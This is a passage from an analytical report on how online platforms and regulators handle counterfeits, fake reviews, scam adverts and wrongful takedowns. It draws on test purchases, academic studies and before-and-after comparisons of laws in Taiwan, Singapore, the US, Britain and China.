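Customs officers have tested a broader range of goods. In a 2019 operation called Mega Flex, they screened about 20,000 packages from China and Hong Kong and found illicit products in nearly 5 per cent (Kammel, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021, *Responsibility for the Sale of Trademark Counterfeits Online*). The rate is far below GAO's, partly because GAO looked for the cheapest versions of four often-copied products. It doesn't measure how common counterfeits are on online marketplaces, since "illicit" covers more than counterfeits and not all the packages came from online shopping sites.

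In June 2025 the British consumer group Which? bought 34 cosmetics from third-party sellers and concluded that 23 were probably counterfeit. The suspected fakes were 4 of 11 items from Amazon, 8 of 11 from eBay, 5 of 6 from TikTok Shop and all 6 from Vinted. Which? compared each item with a genuine one by eye and did no laboratory tests, so these results are less certain than GAO's. The samples are also too small to rank the sites. If Amazon and eBay had the same rate of fakes, a gap at least this large between them would occur by chance about one time in five.

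Still, when GAO and Which? bought cosmetics more than seven years apart, both found mostly fakes. Suspected fakes were not always cheaper than the genuine product. One on Amazon cost £37.90, about £5 more. Some listings had also sold in large numbers, including two on eBay for The Ordinary's skincare that had together sold more than 2,600 items.

Test purchases are less useful for books by invented experts, which have no original to compare them with.

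### Amazon's count of blocked listings

Amazon's own figures are much more reassuring. The company said it blocked more than 10 billion suspected counterfeit listings in 2020, according to The Jordan Times' *Amazon says it blocked 10 billion suspected counterfeit listings*. It said its controls blocked more than 99 per cent of suspected infringing listings in 2024 before brands had to find and report them. It now puts that figure at 99.9 per cent, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon positions itself as frontline defender against counterfeits*.

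These percentages apparently leave out the fakes that nobody noticed. Let *B* be the number of listings Amazon blocks, *R* the number that brands find and report, and *U* the number of fakes that neither finds. Amazon's percentage seems to be

*B*/(*B* + *R*)

but the share of fakes that it stops is

*B*/(*B* + *R* + *U*)

Suppose Amazon blocks 9,990 fakes and brands report another 10. Amazon can then say it blocked 99.9 per cent. If another 500 fakes escape notice, the true share is about 95 per cent, and if 5,000 escape, it is about 67 per cent. Amazon cannot count the unnoticed fakes (*U*) directly, because it would have to notice them first.

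The number of blocked listings also depends on how often fraudsters try. Suppose Amazon's software stops 99.9 per cent of attempts and a seller uses AI to make 1,000 versions of a listing. The seller then has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one onto the site, while Amazon adds roughly 999 blocked listings to its total. Amazon's *Our Impact* reports that blocked attempts have risen by more than 250 per cent. That could mean Amazon has become better at catching fakes, that fraudsters are trying more often, or both.

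Amazon could be right about the 99.9 per cent and Which? about its 4 fakes out of 11, because a single listing that gets through can sell thousands of items. A shopper would want to know the share of completed orders that turn out to be fake, which neither figure measures. Estimating it would require examining a random sample of orders, and only Amazon has the full list to draw from.

The number of counterfeits seized has a similar problem, because either better enforcement or more counterfeiting would increase it. Amazon says it seized more than 15 million in 2025, up from about two million in 2020. Because Amazon counts listings that it suspected, its totals must also include some from honest sellers, but the company does not say how many.

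### How long fake reviews stayed up

Fake reviews offer a rare chance to see what gets past Amazon's checks. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied Facebook groups where sellers offered refunds to people who bought their products on Amazon and left five-star reviews. It found about 23 such groups on a typical day in 2020, averaging 16,000 members each. Facebook sometimes deleted groups, but new ones soon appeared.

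Over nine months, research assistants identified about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers. The researchers repeatedly saved the products' Amazon pages to see which reviews later disappeared. Amazon eventually deleted about 43 per cent of the products' reviews. The products had genuine reviews too, so this figure isn't the share of fake reviews that Amazon caught. The deletions still seem well targeted, because most of the deleted reviews gave five stars.

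Reviews that Amazon deleted had been up for more than 100 days on average, with a median of 53 days, while most sellers recruited reviewers for less than a month. Sellers had usually finished recruiting, and gained most of the extra sales, before Amazon acted.

Sales rose when recruitment began, but the reviews weren't necessarily the cause, because sellers often cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time. To address this, the researchers used a sudden purge in March 2020, when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. They compared 74 products whose sellers started recruiting around the purge with 1,307 whose sellers started at other times. The 74 products gained hardly any reviews and their sales rank worsened by about 22 per cent, while the rank of the other products improved by about 16 per cent.

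So deleting fake reviews quickly works, at least for a while. It also matters to buyers. The share of one-star reviews rose sharply after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, which suggests that the fake reviews had not mostly promoted good products that nobody knew about.

Amazon could also have demoted sellers in its search results for buying reviews. The products kept their better positions for at least two months after the campaigns ended, which suggests to He and colleagues that it didn't. They point out that a platform may gain from fake reviews that increase sales. Amazon's gain is probably smaller than the seller's, though, because many of these buyers would otherwise have bought a rival product on Amazon.

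The data are more than six years old and leave out reviews that Amazon stopped before publication. Amazon says it blocked hundreds of millions of suspected fake reviews in 2025, but it doesn't say how long the ones it missed stayed up. Sellers can now use AI to write the reviews, although a review marked as a verified purchase still requires someone to buy the product.

### An advert for an invented scam

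Investigators can avoid having to work out whether a product or review is fake by inventing the fraud themselves. In November 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz advertised an imaginary investment scheme on Facebook and Instagram. It offered a return of 10 per cent a week, which compounds to more than 14,000 per cent a year. He bought the adverts under his real name through resellers of Meta's advertising, and none of the resellers objected when he told them that the adverts would break Meta's rules.

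The adverts ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Dozens got in touch. Horwitz took no money, and told them that he was a reporter and that the offer was too good to be true.

Meta's software seems to have been able to spot the problem, because it quickly shut down an early test advert that Horwitz placed without a reseller. The later adverts benefited from the special treatment that Meta gives the large agencies behind the resellers. This supports the internal documents, in which Meta's staff described the same weakness, and suggests that better detection would achieve little if Meta exempted the accounts fraudsters use.

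Meta then offered to make the adverts more persuasive with its AI tool. The tool produced 10 variations, some with AI-generated people, and one included the claim "a steady weekly income with our proven system." Horwitz had not supplied that claim and did not use it. This is useful evidence for plaintiffs like those in *Bouck v. Meta*, who argued that Meta's tools had helped write the lies, because Horwitz could identify exactly which words were his.

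Meta replied that it prohibited some of the reselling arrangements involved. After Reuters presented its evidence, Meta deleted its public directory of advertising partners and put the programme under review.

This was a single test, so it can't show how often Meta stops such adverts. A test like this also can't measure how much money people would have lost, because an honest tester has to stop before anyone pays. But a real fraudster would have been less candid than Horwitz, so would presumably have found it at least as easy to get the adverts published.

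### What happens when people report fraud

A platform that misses a fraud at first can still act when someone reports it. The worst known record of handling such reports is in Meta's internal documents. Meta's staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports of scam messages a week in 2023 and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of them, according to Reuters stories that The Pulitzer Prizes republished. Meta aimed to cut that share to no more than 75 per cent, or about 75,000 reports a week.

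One of the stories describes a Canadian air force recruiter whose hijacked Facebook account promoted a cryptocurrency scam. She estimated that she and her friends had reported the account more than 100 times. Before Meta took it down, a former colleague had lost C$40,000 and the fraudsters had cheated at least four others.

The 146 reports from Singapore's police failed for a different reason. Meta's staff did review them, but thought that 77 per cent of the scams violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter." These scams included fake concert tickets, designer clothes at 80 per cent off and job adverts from people posing as technology companies. More reviewers would not have helped with these, because the rules were too narrow.

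The two weaknesses can compound each other. If a platform's rules cover 23 per cent of scams and it acts on 4 per cent of the valid reports about them, it will remove about 9 of every 1,000 scams that people report. (Meta's two figures come from different kinds of report, so this is only an illustration.)

Newer tests have examined how platforms handle reports under the Digital Services Act, which requires them to give users a way to report illegal content. Between December 2025 and March 2026, consumer groups in 13 countries reported 893 adverts that they considered financial scams. BEUC's *Sponsored by Scammers* (2026), from the federation that coordinated the test, gives the results:

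| | Meta | TikTok | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts reported | 503 | 360 | 30 |
| Removed after the report | 146 (29%) | 79 (22%) | 18 (60%) |
| Report rejected | 216 (43%) | 74 (21%) | 7 (23%) |
| Report ignored | 90 (18%) | 73 (20%) | 5 (17%) |
| Advert gone before review | 51 (10%) | 134 (37%) | 0 |

The adverts in the last row make it hard to compare Meta and TikTok. If they count as successes, TikTok dealt with 59 per cent of the adverts and Meta with 39 per cent. If they don't count at all, the figures are 35 and 32 per cent. TikTok may have found these adverts itself, but some campaigns might have ended after reaching their victims. Google's result is based on only 30 adverts.

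The consumer groups also chose the adverts and decided which were fraudulent, and BEUC was preparing a complaint against all three companies. A platform could argue that some of the reports it rejected concerned lawful adverts. But the companies also ignored 168 reports, nearly a fifth of the total, which is harder to excuse.

Online marketplaces seem more likely to act on a report from a consumer group than on one from an ordinary shopper. In Euroconsumers' *Systemic failures in product compliance on TEMU and Shein* (2025), the Belgian group Testachats describes buying 81 products each from Temu and Shein and having laboratories test their safety. Almost two-thirds of the Temu products and 73 per cent of the Shein products failed. When Testachats reported dangerous items under its own name, Shein removed them within days and warned some of the buyers, while Temu took several weeks to respond.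 When its staff posed as ordinary shoppers, both sites sent standard replies and did nothing.

However, Testachats used its own name to report products with serious defects, while the supposed shoppers reported visible faults such as a missing safety mark. The sites may therefore have been responding partly to the severity of the problem. A fairer test would send the same report under both Testachats' name and a shopper's.

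Neither site removed similar products that Testachats had not reported. Which? found the same problem after Britain's product safety office warned about a dangerous ladder. Which?'s *Hundreds of potentially deadly items found on online marketplaces* counts 142 nearly identical ladders on sale across 21 platforms. Finanzfluss had the same problem with Meta, and AI-made adverts are harder to match to one another than ladders are.

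### Removing lawful material by mistake

Some of the same systems can remove legitimate material far too readily. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a famous nineteenth-century political essay, long out of copyright, through ten internet providers. Under another identity, the group then complained that the copies infringed copyright, and seven of the ten providers took them down. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) describes this and similar experiments in a review of research on over-removal.

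Researchers at Oxford did the same with a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. A British provider removed it without question, while an American one first asked the complainant to confirm the claim under penalty of perjury, as US copyright law requires. The test involved only two companies, but it suggests that asking slightly more of complainants can prevent some false reports. In India, Rishabh Dara sent companies increasingly unreasonable removal requests, and some removed even material he had not complained about.

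These experiments are old and small. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, studied real copyright notices on a much larger scale. They examined a sample of about 1,800 from the 108 million requests that Google's search engine received in six months of 2013, according to *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*, an entry in Copyright Evidence, a database of copyright research. They considered 28 per cent of the requests questionable.

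Google was acting on 97.5 per cent of takedown requests, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*. Even if every request it refused had been among the questionable 28 per cent, it would still have accepted about nine in ten of those. Automated systems sent many of the notices, but Karaganis told TorrentFreak that people made even more mistakes on average. Automation was a problem because it produced too many notices for anyone to check properly.

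A notice counted as "questionable" raises a legitimate doubt about its validity, but it can still correctly identify a pirated film. A commentary published by the University of Akron criticizes the study as narrow, misleading and overstated in its findings. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society cautions that many studies of over-removal come from people with a particular interest in free expression, and that there is less research on platforms that ignore valid complaints.

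The error rate in removal requests depends heavily on who sends them. In a study of 9,890 requests about Israeli websites, two-thirds had nothing to do with copyright, and most of those came from one person trying to remove unflattering material. But at least 88 per cent of the requests that did concern copyright were clearly justified. An earlier study of notices to Google found that 55 per cent involved disputes between competitors, which is worrying for marketplaces because rivals there have a motive to file false reports.

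Appeals reveal only some of the mistakes. A French government survey implied that more than 700,000 people had successfully challenged the blocking of something they uploaded. In a separate survey of 1,296 people, only 34 per cent said they would challenge a removal they believed was wrong. A platform that treats a lack of appeals as proof of accuracy will therefore underestimate its error rate.

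### How a platform can remove too little and too much

Platforms can ignore obvious scams and also delete a text by John Stuart Mill because leaving up a fraud and removing an honest seller are separate mistakes. A platform can make both in large numbers if it treats different kinds of report differently.

Suppose a marketplace receives 1,000 notices from brands and 1,000 fraud reports from buyers, and 900 of each are correct. It accepts 98 per cent of the brands' notices and 4 per cent of the buyers' reports without looking closely at either. (The figures are illustrative, but the acceptance rates are close to Google's for copyright and Meta's for scam messages.)

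| | Brands' notices | Buyers' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds removed | 882 | 36 |
| Frauds left up | 18 | 864 |
| Honest sellers removed | 98 | 4 |

Altogether, the marketplace leaves up 882 reported frauds and removes 102 honest sellers. If it accepted 98 per cent of the buyers' reports as well, it would leave up 36 frauds but remove 196 honest sellers. Changing the acceptance rate therefore reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other.

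To reduce both kinds of error, the marketplace has to examine the reports. If its staff read all 2,000 and judged 90 per cent of them correctly, they would leave up 180 frauds and remove 20 honest sellers. At $5 a report, that would cost $10,000, whereas accepting or rejecting reports according to who sent them costs almost nothing.

American law encourages this shortcut. Section 512 protects a host that removes material after a copyright notice, and Section 230 usually protects one that ignores a report of an ordinary scam. A company that wanted only to avoid lawsuits would accept nearly all copyright notices and spend little on scam reports. Google's and Meta's rates fit that pattern, but they come from different companies and different years, so other explanations are possible.

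Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested a way to make wrongful removals more expensive for platforms. In their experiment, people could pay a deposit to challenge a removal before an independent adjudicator. If they won, they got the deposit back at the platform's expense. This discouraged platforms from removing everything that anyone reported, and more cases ended with the right decision. A deposit might also deter fraudsters, who would expect to lose it, though it could deter honest sellers who are short of money too.

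The scheme would not help the air force recruiter's friends, because the platform pays nothing when it wrongly leaves a fraud up. The EU's planned refund rules would make the platform pay for that mistake, but only when fraudsters impersonate the victim's bank.

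## Before and after new legal duties: what changed when platforms had to check advertisers and sellers

A test advert or test purchase shows how a platform behaves at one moment. To find out whether a law changed that behaviour, researchers have to compare how the platform behaved before and after the law took effect, and work out what would have happened without it.

### What a before-and-after comparison needs

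To measure the effect of a new legal duty, researchers need a date that separates "before" from "after". They also need a comparison group that the law did not affect, such as a similar country, because fraud rises and falls for many other reasons. Finally, they have to check for displacement, which is when fraud blocked in one place moves to another country, platform or seller account.

Suppose, for illustration, that two countries each have 1,000 scam adverts a week, and arrests abroad then cut the number to 700 in both. In the same month, the first country makes platforms verify advertisers, and fraudsters respond by moving another 100 adverts a week to the second country. The first country ends up with 600 adverts a week and the second with 800.

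| How someone measures the law's effect | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare the first country before and after | 400 fewer adverts |
| Subtract the second country's fall of 200 | 200 fewer |
| True effect in the first country | 100 fewer |
| True effect in both countries together | none |

Using the second country as a comparison group gives an estimate that is closer to the truth but still twice the law's real effect in the first country. This method counts each displaced advert twice, once as a fall in the first country and again as a rise in the second.

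### Taiwan's two laws

Between June and December 2023, Taiwanese police asked social media companies to take down about 50,000 investment adverts. About 81 per cent of them impersonated well-known stock market experts and financial advisers, according to the Taipei Times (2024).

A law passed that year required platforms to verify anyone who advertised financial products. Regulators also privately told Meta to respond to fraud reports within 24 hours. Meta asked for more time and got it, but months later the regulators were still dissatisfied, according to the Reuters story in Carrier Management.

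The available figures suggest that the 2023 law did little. Taiwan's National Police Agency (2024) reported that police found nearly 103,000 fake investment adverts between January and late August 2024, about 98,000 of them on Meta's platforms. It also reported that 97.9 per cent of July's victims of online investment scams first saw the scam in a Meta advert. The police may have searched harder than in 2023, so these counts don't prove that the problem grew, but there is no sign that it shrank.

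The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act of July 2024 went much further. It applies to large advertising platforms, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs named Google, Meta, TikTok and the company behind the messaging service LINE. Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by a law firm, sets out their main duties:

- From 1 January 2025, they must verify who places and who pays for every advert, and disclose this on the advert.
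- They must label adverts that use an AI-made likeness of a person.
- They must remove or block a suspected scam advert within 24 hours of learning about it, and suspend the advertiser's account.
- If they fail to do this, they may have to compensate victims jointly with the advertiser.

The Act also protects platforms from paying damages to advertisers they suspend while complying with it. Platforms therefore risk little by removing too much, as is also the case under the American TAKE IT DOWN Act.

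Meta's staff wrote that regulators in Taiwan would fine the company $180,000 for every unverified scam advert. They calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profits there, and that leaving would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

Other figures in the documents help explain this decision. Meta estimated that about 18 per cent of its advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke its rules against deception or banned products. At $180,000 each, fines on 1,900 adverts would have cancelled out that revenue. In the worst week of 2024, the ministry's scanning software found 77,484 high-risk investment adverts on the platforms it monitored. Elsewhere, Meta had expected to earn more from scam adverts than regulators would ever fine it.

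The fines Taiwan actually imposed were much smaller. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million (about $33,000) in May 2025 over two adverts that did not disclose who was behind them, and that the next fine was NT$15 million for 23 adverts, or about $22,000 each. In August, Meta had to pay NT$2.5 million for missing the 24-hour deadline after Taipei's city government reported false adverts. The ministry put the year's total at about $590,000, which is less than Meta's Taiwanese advertising earns in three hours. So the threat seems to have mattered more than the money collected. For serious violations, the Act also lets the government restrict traffic to a platform or block access to it, which would cost Meta far more.

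### Why the estimates of success differ

In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam adverts in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29 per cent. In late 2025, Taiwan's ministry told Reuters that stricter regulation had cut investment scam adverts by 96 per cent and impersonation adverts by 94 per cent. Its later statement, *United Against Fraud* (2026), reports larger falls. Other official figures conflict with these, including a count from Taiwan's financial regulator reported by Chen (2025) and police figures published on the technology site kocpc.

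| What someone counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Scam adverts in Meta's tests | Immediately after verification | down by up to 29% |
| High-risk investment adverts found by the ministry's scanner | Worst week of 2024 to June 2026 average | 77,484 to 388 a week |
| Impersonation adverts found by the scanner | Worst week of 2024 to June 2026 average | 38,139 to 670 a week |
| Scam adverts on Meta and Google logged by the financial regulator | January–May 2024 to January–May 2025 | up 7.1% |
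| All phone and online fraud cases | August 2024 to July 2026 | down 43% |
| Losses in those cases | August 2024 to July 2026 | down 71% |

The ministry's and Meta's figures could both be right, because the ministry's cover investment and impersonation scams, while Meta's apparently covers scam adverts of all kinds. If investment and impersonation adverts made up a hypothetical 30 per cent of the total, a 96 per cent fall in them would reduce the total by about 29 per cent, even if the number of other scam adverts stayed the same.

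They also measured different policies. Meta was testing verification, while the ministry's figures reflect everything that happened over a year or more, including its own scanner, a website where people report scams, and Meta's use of facial recognition to find fake celebrity adverts. In a September 2026 statement, the ministry said that platforms also used the fraud patterns it reported to train their detection software. The 96 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how much verification contributed.

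Comparing an average month with the worst week of 2024 exaggerates the fall, but not by much. Even if a typical week in 2024 had only a tenth as many investment adverts as the worst week, the fall to 388 would still be 95 per cent.

Fraudsters may also have learned to make adverts that the scanner misses. The financial regulator's count rose in early 2025, while the ministry's fell sharply. The regulator's count depends on people finding and reporting adverts, so it could have risen because they became more alert. But Meta's monthly removals in Taiwan also rose, from roughly 350,000 scam adverts to 450,000. It said it had removed 7.8 million between March 2024 and December 2025, and that the total had reached 10.9 million by mid-July 2026. Verification has evidently not stopped fraudsters from trying to advertise, and Meta still has to screen out many of their adverts.

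The police figures are more useful for judging whether people are better off. Cases and losses both fell over a period that includes the start of verification. That is consistent with the law having worked, although a comparison with a similar country would strengthen the evidence. The 43 per cent fall in all fraud cases is much smaller than the fall in scam adverts, partly because many frauds never involved an advert.

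### Blocked adverts that ran in other countries

Meta's documents contain unusually direct evidence of displacement, because the company could track the same advertisers across countries. An advertiser on Facebook can choose several countries at once. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed the adverts more often in the other countries the advertiser had chosen.

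Suppose a fraudster spends $1,000 a day, divided equally between Taiwan and three other countries. If Meta blocks the adverts in Taiwan, the advertising software can move that $250 to the other three, raising spending in each to about $333. Taiwan's figures improve, but Meta still earns $1,000 and as many people may lose money as before. A study that compared Taiwan with one of the other three countries would also overestimate the benefit to Taiwan.

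A March 2025 document said that revenue from the blocked adverts was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and added, "This would go for harm as well." Reuters reported that Meta recovered much of the lost revenue this way but did not give the exact amount, so the net reduction in fraud worldwide can't be calculated. Briefing notes prepared for Mark Zuckerberg warned that regulators in the newly affected countries were likely to respond with their own crackdowns. Reuters could not establish whether he saw the notes.

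Some fraudulent adverts should be harder to move between countries than others. A fake video of a Taiwanese stock market commentator is of little use in Brazil, whereas a fake shop's advert for a heated robe works almost anywhere. Verification in one country may therefore reduce local impersonation more than it reduces fake shops. AI translation and dubbing will probably narrow this difference.

Fraudsters can also stay in the country and stop advertising. In December 2025 Meta warned that scammers in Taiwan were turning to private messages, posing as the victim's friends, according to mashdigi's *Meta removed 780 million fraudulent ads in Taiwan*. (The article's text gives the number as 7.8 million.) The article also reports that investment fraud cases and losses had both fallen by more than 70 per cent since August 2024, so the scammers had probably not replaced all their lost business.

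### Singapore's partial checks

Singapore moved more gradually. Its E-Commerce Code took effect in June 2024 and initially let Facebook and Carousell, an online marketplace, check only selected sellers and advertisers against government records. If reported scams did not fall significantly within about six months, the government would make them check everyone. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Assessment of Carousell’s and Meta’s Enhanced Verification Measures* (2025) gives the results:

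| Service | Period in 2024 | Change in reported scams |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook Marketplace | May to November | down 55% |
| Carousell | June to December | down 11% |
| Facebook adverts | June to December | up 12% |

A general fall in fraud can't explain results this different over nearly the same months. But the services chose which users to check, and the assessment does not include the number chosen. The figure for adverts is the least reliable, because the police counted paid adverts together with unpaid posts, which Meta's checks did not cover. The ministry decided not to require checks on every Marketplace seller and gave Carousell six more months. Meta said it would verify all Facebook advertisers by the end of June 2025.

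Carousell's extra months produced a mixed result. From April to June 2025, reported scams on the site fell to 720, from 1,125 in the same months of 2024, but e-commerce scams rose from 470 to 513, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Enhanced Verification Measures by Carousell Under the E-Commerce Code* (2025). Other reported scams therefore fell by about two-thirds, from 655 to 207.

Police found that fraudsters were increasingly using verified accounts. Some stole the login details or paid the owners to hand over their accounts. Others verified new accounts with stolen or purchased credentials for Singpass, the national digital identity system. Carousell agreed to make logins more secure, suspend accounts that owners had handed over, and block the reuse of any Singpass identity linked to a suspended scam account.

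In September 2025, Singapore also ordered Meta to deal with Facebook scams that used the images of key government office holders. Police then saw fewer scams involving those people, but fraudsters switched to impersonating others whom the order did not name. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026) describes a second order, which extended the protection to other office holders and to people whom police considered likely targets. It also required facial recognition for notable Facebook users by the end of June 2026. The Finanzfluss judgment in Germany has the same limitation as the first order.

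### What happened in Singapore in 2026

Reported scams in Singapore fell by 14.4 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with the same period in 2025. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) breaks the figures down by how fraudsters first contacted their victims:

| First contact | Change in cases |
|---|---|
| Facebook | down 35.9% |
| TikTok | down 16.2% |
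| Instagram | down 10.3% |
| Carousell | up 17.1% |
| Phone calls | down 49.1% |

Facebook's cases fell by more than twice as much as those on TikTok, which did not yet have to verify advertisers under the code. But the orders about impersonation, which applied only to Facebook, may explain more of its improvement than advertiser verification does, because Meta sells adverts for Facebook and Instagram through the same system and Instagram did worse than TikTok. Some fraudsters may also have moved from Facebook to Instagram and TikTok, which would make TikTok a less reliable comparison group.

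Phone calls are also a poor comparison. Cases that began with a call fell further than those on Facebook, but phone companies had their own crackdown and blocked more than 70 million suspected scam calls in those six months. Carousell's increase may have more to do with the popularity of Pokémon cards than with verification, since scams involving the cards rose from 279 cases to 605 across Singapore. Many of the sellers in these cases took payment for cards they promised to deliver months later.

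Fraudulent adverts continued after Meta's deadline for verifying advertisers. At least 246 people reported phishing scams that began with adverts on Facebook, Instagram or TikTok between July and early October 2026, and lost at least S$1.4 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Phishing Scams Involving Fraudulent Social Media Advertisements* (2026). Later in October, the police warned about Facebook adverts in which AI-generated police officers offered to recover money lost to scams.

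Fraudsters can also get around advertiser checks by using unpaid pages. Singapore temporarily exempted Facebook pages from verification in 2024, and the ministry later found that fraudsters were behind a significant share of e-commerce scams there. In July 2026, after a tip-off from Singapore's police, Meta acted against 3.64 million dormant pages on Facebook and Instagram (Sun, 2026, *3.6m 'shell pages' on Facebook, Instagram found primed for scams*).

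Singapore has since tightened its rules. By 31 January 2027, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok must verify advertisers against government records and block adverts from unlicensed financial firms (Chee, 2026, *Social media platforms must verify advertisers’ identities under new Singapore code*). The maximum fine is S$1 million, plus S$100,000 for each day a breach continues after conviction. The government has proposed raising the maximum penalty to S$10 million.

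### Google's ban on uncertified pharmacies

Google's pharmacy adverts are a better comparison than either of these, because researchers could follow where people went after the adverts disappeared. For years Google let Canadian online pharmacies advertise prescription drugs to Americans, although importing the drugs was generally illegal. In 2009 it learned that federal prosecutors were investigating, and in February 2010 it barred pharmacies from advertising to Americans unless the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy had certified them.

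In August 2011 Google agreed to forfeit $500 million to avoid prosecution. The sum covered Google's revenue from the adverts and the Canadian pharmacies' revenue from American customers, so Google gave up more than it had made, unlike a platform that pays a fine out of its profits from fraud. Section 230 would not have protected Google from federal criminal charges. Google's ban came 18 months before the forfeiture, so the investigation, not the payment, led it to act.

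The economists Matthew Chesnes, Weijia Dai and Ginger Zhe Jin studied the ban in *Banning Foreign Pharmacies from Sponsored Search* (2017), using records of Americans' clicks to compare three groups of pharmacy websites. The first group had the required certification and could keep advertising. The ban applied to the second group, which had certification only from other bodies and included many Canadian sites, and to the third, which had no certification.

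Both groups of banned pharmacies lost clicks. Those with other certification recovered some of the lost traffic through Google's ordinary search results, which the ban did not affect, but their total still fell. Chesnes, Dai and Jin found no similar recovery for pharmacies without any certification.

The study measured clicks, so it can't show how many people bought fake or dangerous medicine before or after the ban. Some of the banned pharmacies sold genuine drugs at lower prices, and the ban may have done their customers more harm than good. Fraudulent shops might also recover less easily than these pharmacies did. Someone who wants cheap medicine will search again when the advert disappears, but few people would look for a fake investment scheme they had never heard of.

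### British checks on financial advertisers

Since September 2021, Google has required companies that advertise financial services in Britain to show that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has authorised them, or that they qualify for an exemption. The FCA had pressed Google to act, and had paid for Google adverts warning people about scams.

This check is stricter than identity verification, because a fraudster with a genuine passport still needs FCA authorisation. It is also fairly easy to do, since the FCA publishes a register of authorised firms. Fraudsters can try to get around it by copying a real firm's details, so Google has to confirm that the advertiser belongs to the firm it names.

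A fall in scam adverts on Google would not show that the rule reduced investment fraud, because fraudsters could have moved to social media. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54 per cent of losses from payment scams in 2023, according to Reuters stories that The Pulitzer Prizes republished. The figure is consistent with such a move, but it covers only one year and includes scams unrelated to investments. A proper test would track investment scams on both Google and Facebook, starting before September 2021. Ofcom's (2026) proposed advertising code would cover both search and social media.

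### Identity checks on marketplace sellers

In the United States, the INFORM Consumers Act has applied to online marketplaces since June 2023. A marketplace must collect and verify the bank details, tax number and contact details of any seller who makes at least 200 sales worth a total of $5,000 or more in a year. Sellers with revenue of $20,000 or more must generally also give buyers their name and contact details. The marketplace must suspend sellers who don't comply and can face a penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation.

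The threshold exempts people who sell a few old clothes, but fraudulent sellers can also stay below it. A seller could take payment for 199 robes at $60 each, collect $11,940, and then open another account under a different name. AI makes the new shop easy to create. The marketplace's ordinary checks might catch this, but the Act would not require the marketplace to verify either account.

Researchers could also use the Act's 200-sale threshold to study its effects, by comparing complaints about sellers just above and just below it, before and after June 2023. They would have to check whether dishonest sellers had begun limiting themselves to 199 sales. The FTC's early enforcement has concerned disclosure more than fraud. In September 2025 Temu agreed to pay $2 million to settle allegations that it had failed to give shoppers required information about sellers and an adequate way to report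 suspicious ones.

China's E-Commerce Law, in force since January 2019, has no comparable sales threshold for verification. A platform must verify the identity, address and licences of the businesses that sell through it and update the records regularly. The platform shares liability with a seller if it knew or should have known that the seller was infringing intellectual property and did not take the necessary steps. This resembles the American *Inwood* test, but the Chinese law also deals with false complaints. Someone who complains in bad faith owes the seller double damages. A seller who denies the infringement can have the listing restored if the complainant takes no legal action within 15 days, although losing 15 days of sales in a busy season could still ruin a small shop.

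As passed, the law capped the fine for failing to verify sellers at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), which is small for a large marketplace. It also applies only to trade within China, so a shopper in Belgium who buys a dangerous product from a Chinese seller on Temu has to rely on European law.

### Penalties, proof and reach across borders

| Rule | Penalty | What the authorities must establish | What lies outside the rule |
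|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's advertiser checks | About $17,000 to $22,000 per undisclosed advertiser so far; blocking possible | The advert does not identify who placed and paid for it | The same advert in other countries; private messages |
| Singapore's codes and orders | Up to S$1 million, plus S$100,000 a day after conviction | The company did not do what the code or order required | Users elsewhere; people an order does not cover |
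| Google's pharmacy ban | $500 million forfeiture after an investigation | Google knowingly helped illegal sales, in a case it settled | Ordinary search results |
| Google's British finance rule | None specific to the rule, which is Google's own | The advertiser is not on the FCA's register | Other platforms |
| INFORM Consumers Act | More than $50,000 per violation | The marketplace did not verify or disclose a seller's details | Sellers below the threshold |
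| China's E-Commerce Law | Up to 500,000 yuan for failing to verify sellers | The platform did not check or record a seller's details | Exports to other countries |

A penalty's size matters mainly relative to what the platform earns from the conduct. Google's forfeiture was slightly more than 1 per cent of its 2011 revenue, but it exceeded everything Google had earned from the pharmacies. Similarly, Taiwan's fines applied to each advert, so they could add up to more than the market was worth to Meta.

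Large fines may not always be necessary, though. Meta agreed to verify its advertisers in Singapore under the threat of a much smaller penalty. Verification in a small country costs Meta little if it can show the blocked adverts elsewhere, so a modest threat may be enough. Meta estimated that verifying advertisers everywhere would cost about $2 billion before any lost revenue, so persuading it to do that would take a much larger threat. Voluntary commitments seem to achieve less. After Meta helped Hong Kong's regulators draft an anti-scam charter, its lobbyist told colleagues that the final wording "does not introduce new commitments."

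Taiwan's rule is also easy to enforce. An official can see that an advert names no one, without having to prove that it is fraudulent or that Meta knew about it. In Singapore, the authorities planned to assess Meta's compliance with the first impersonation order from documents that Meta would submit, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Whether Meta Complied with Implementation Directive* (2025). That gives the company more influence over the evidence. But compliance with an easily enforced rule may not mean less fraud, since verified advertisers can still lie, and Carousell's experience suggests that fraudsters will pay for a verified account if they need one.

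None of these rules has much effect outside the country or platform that adopted it. Meta could do more than any single government, because it could refuse to show an advert in any country once the advertiser had failed verification in Taiwan. It would then lose the revenue that its software now recovers by showing such adverts in other countries.

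## Before and after financial penalties: card networks, banks and music distributors

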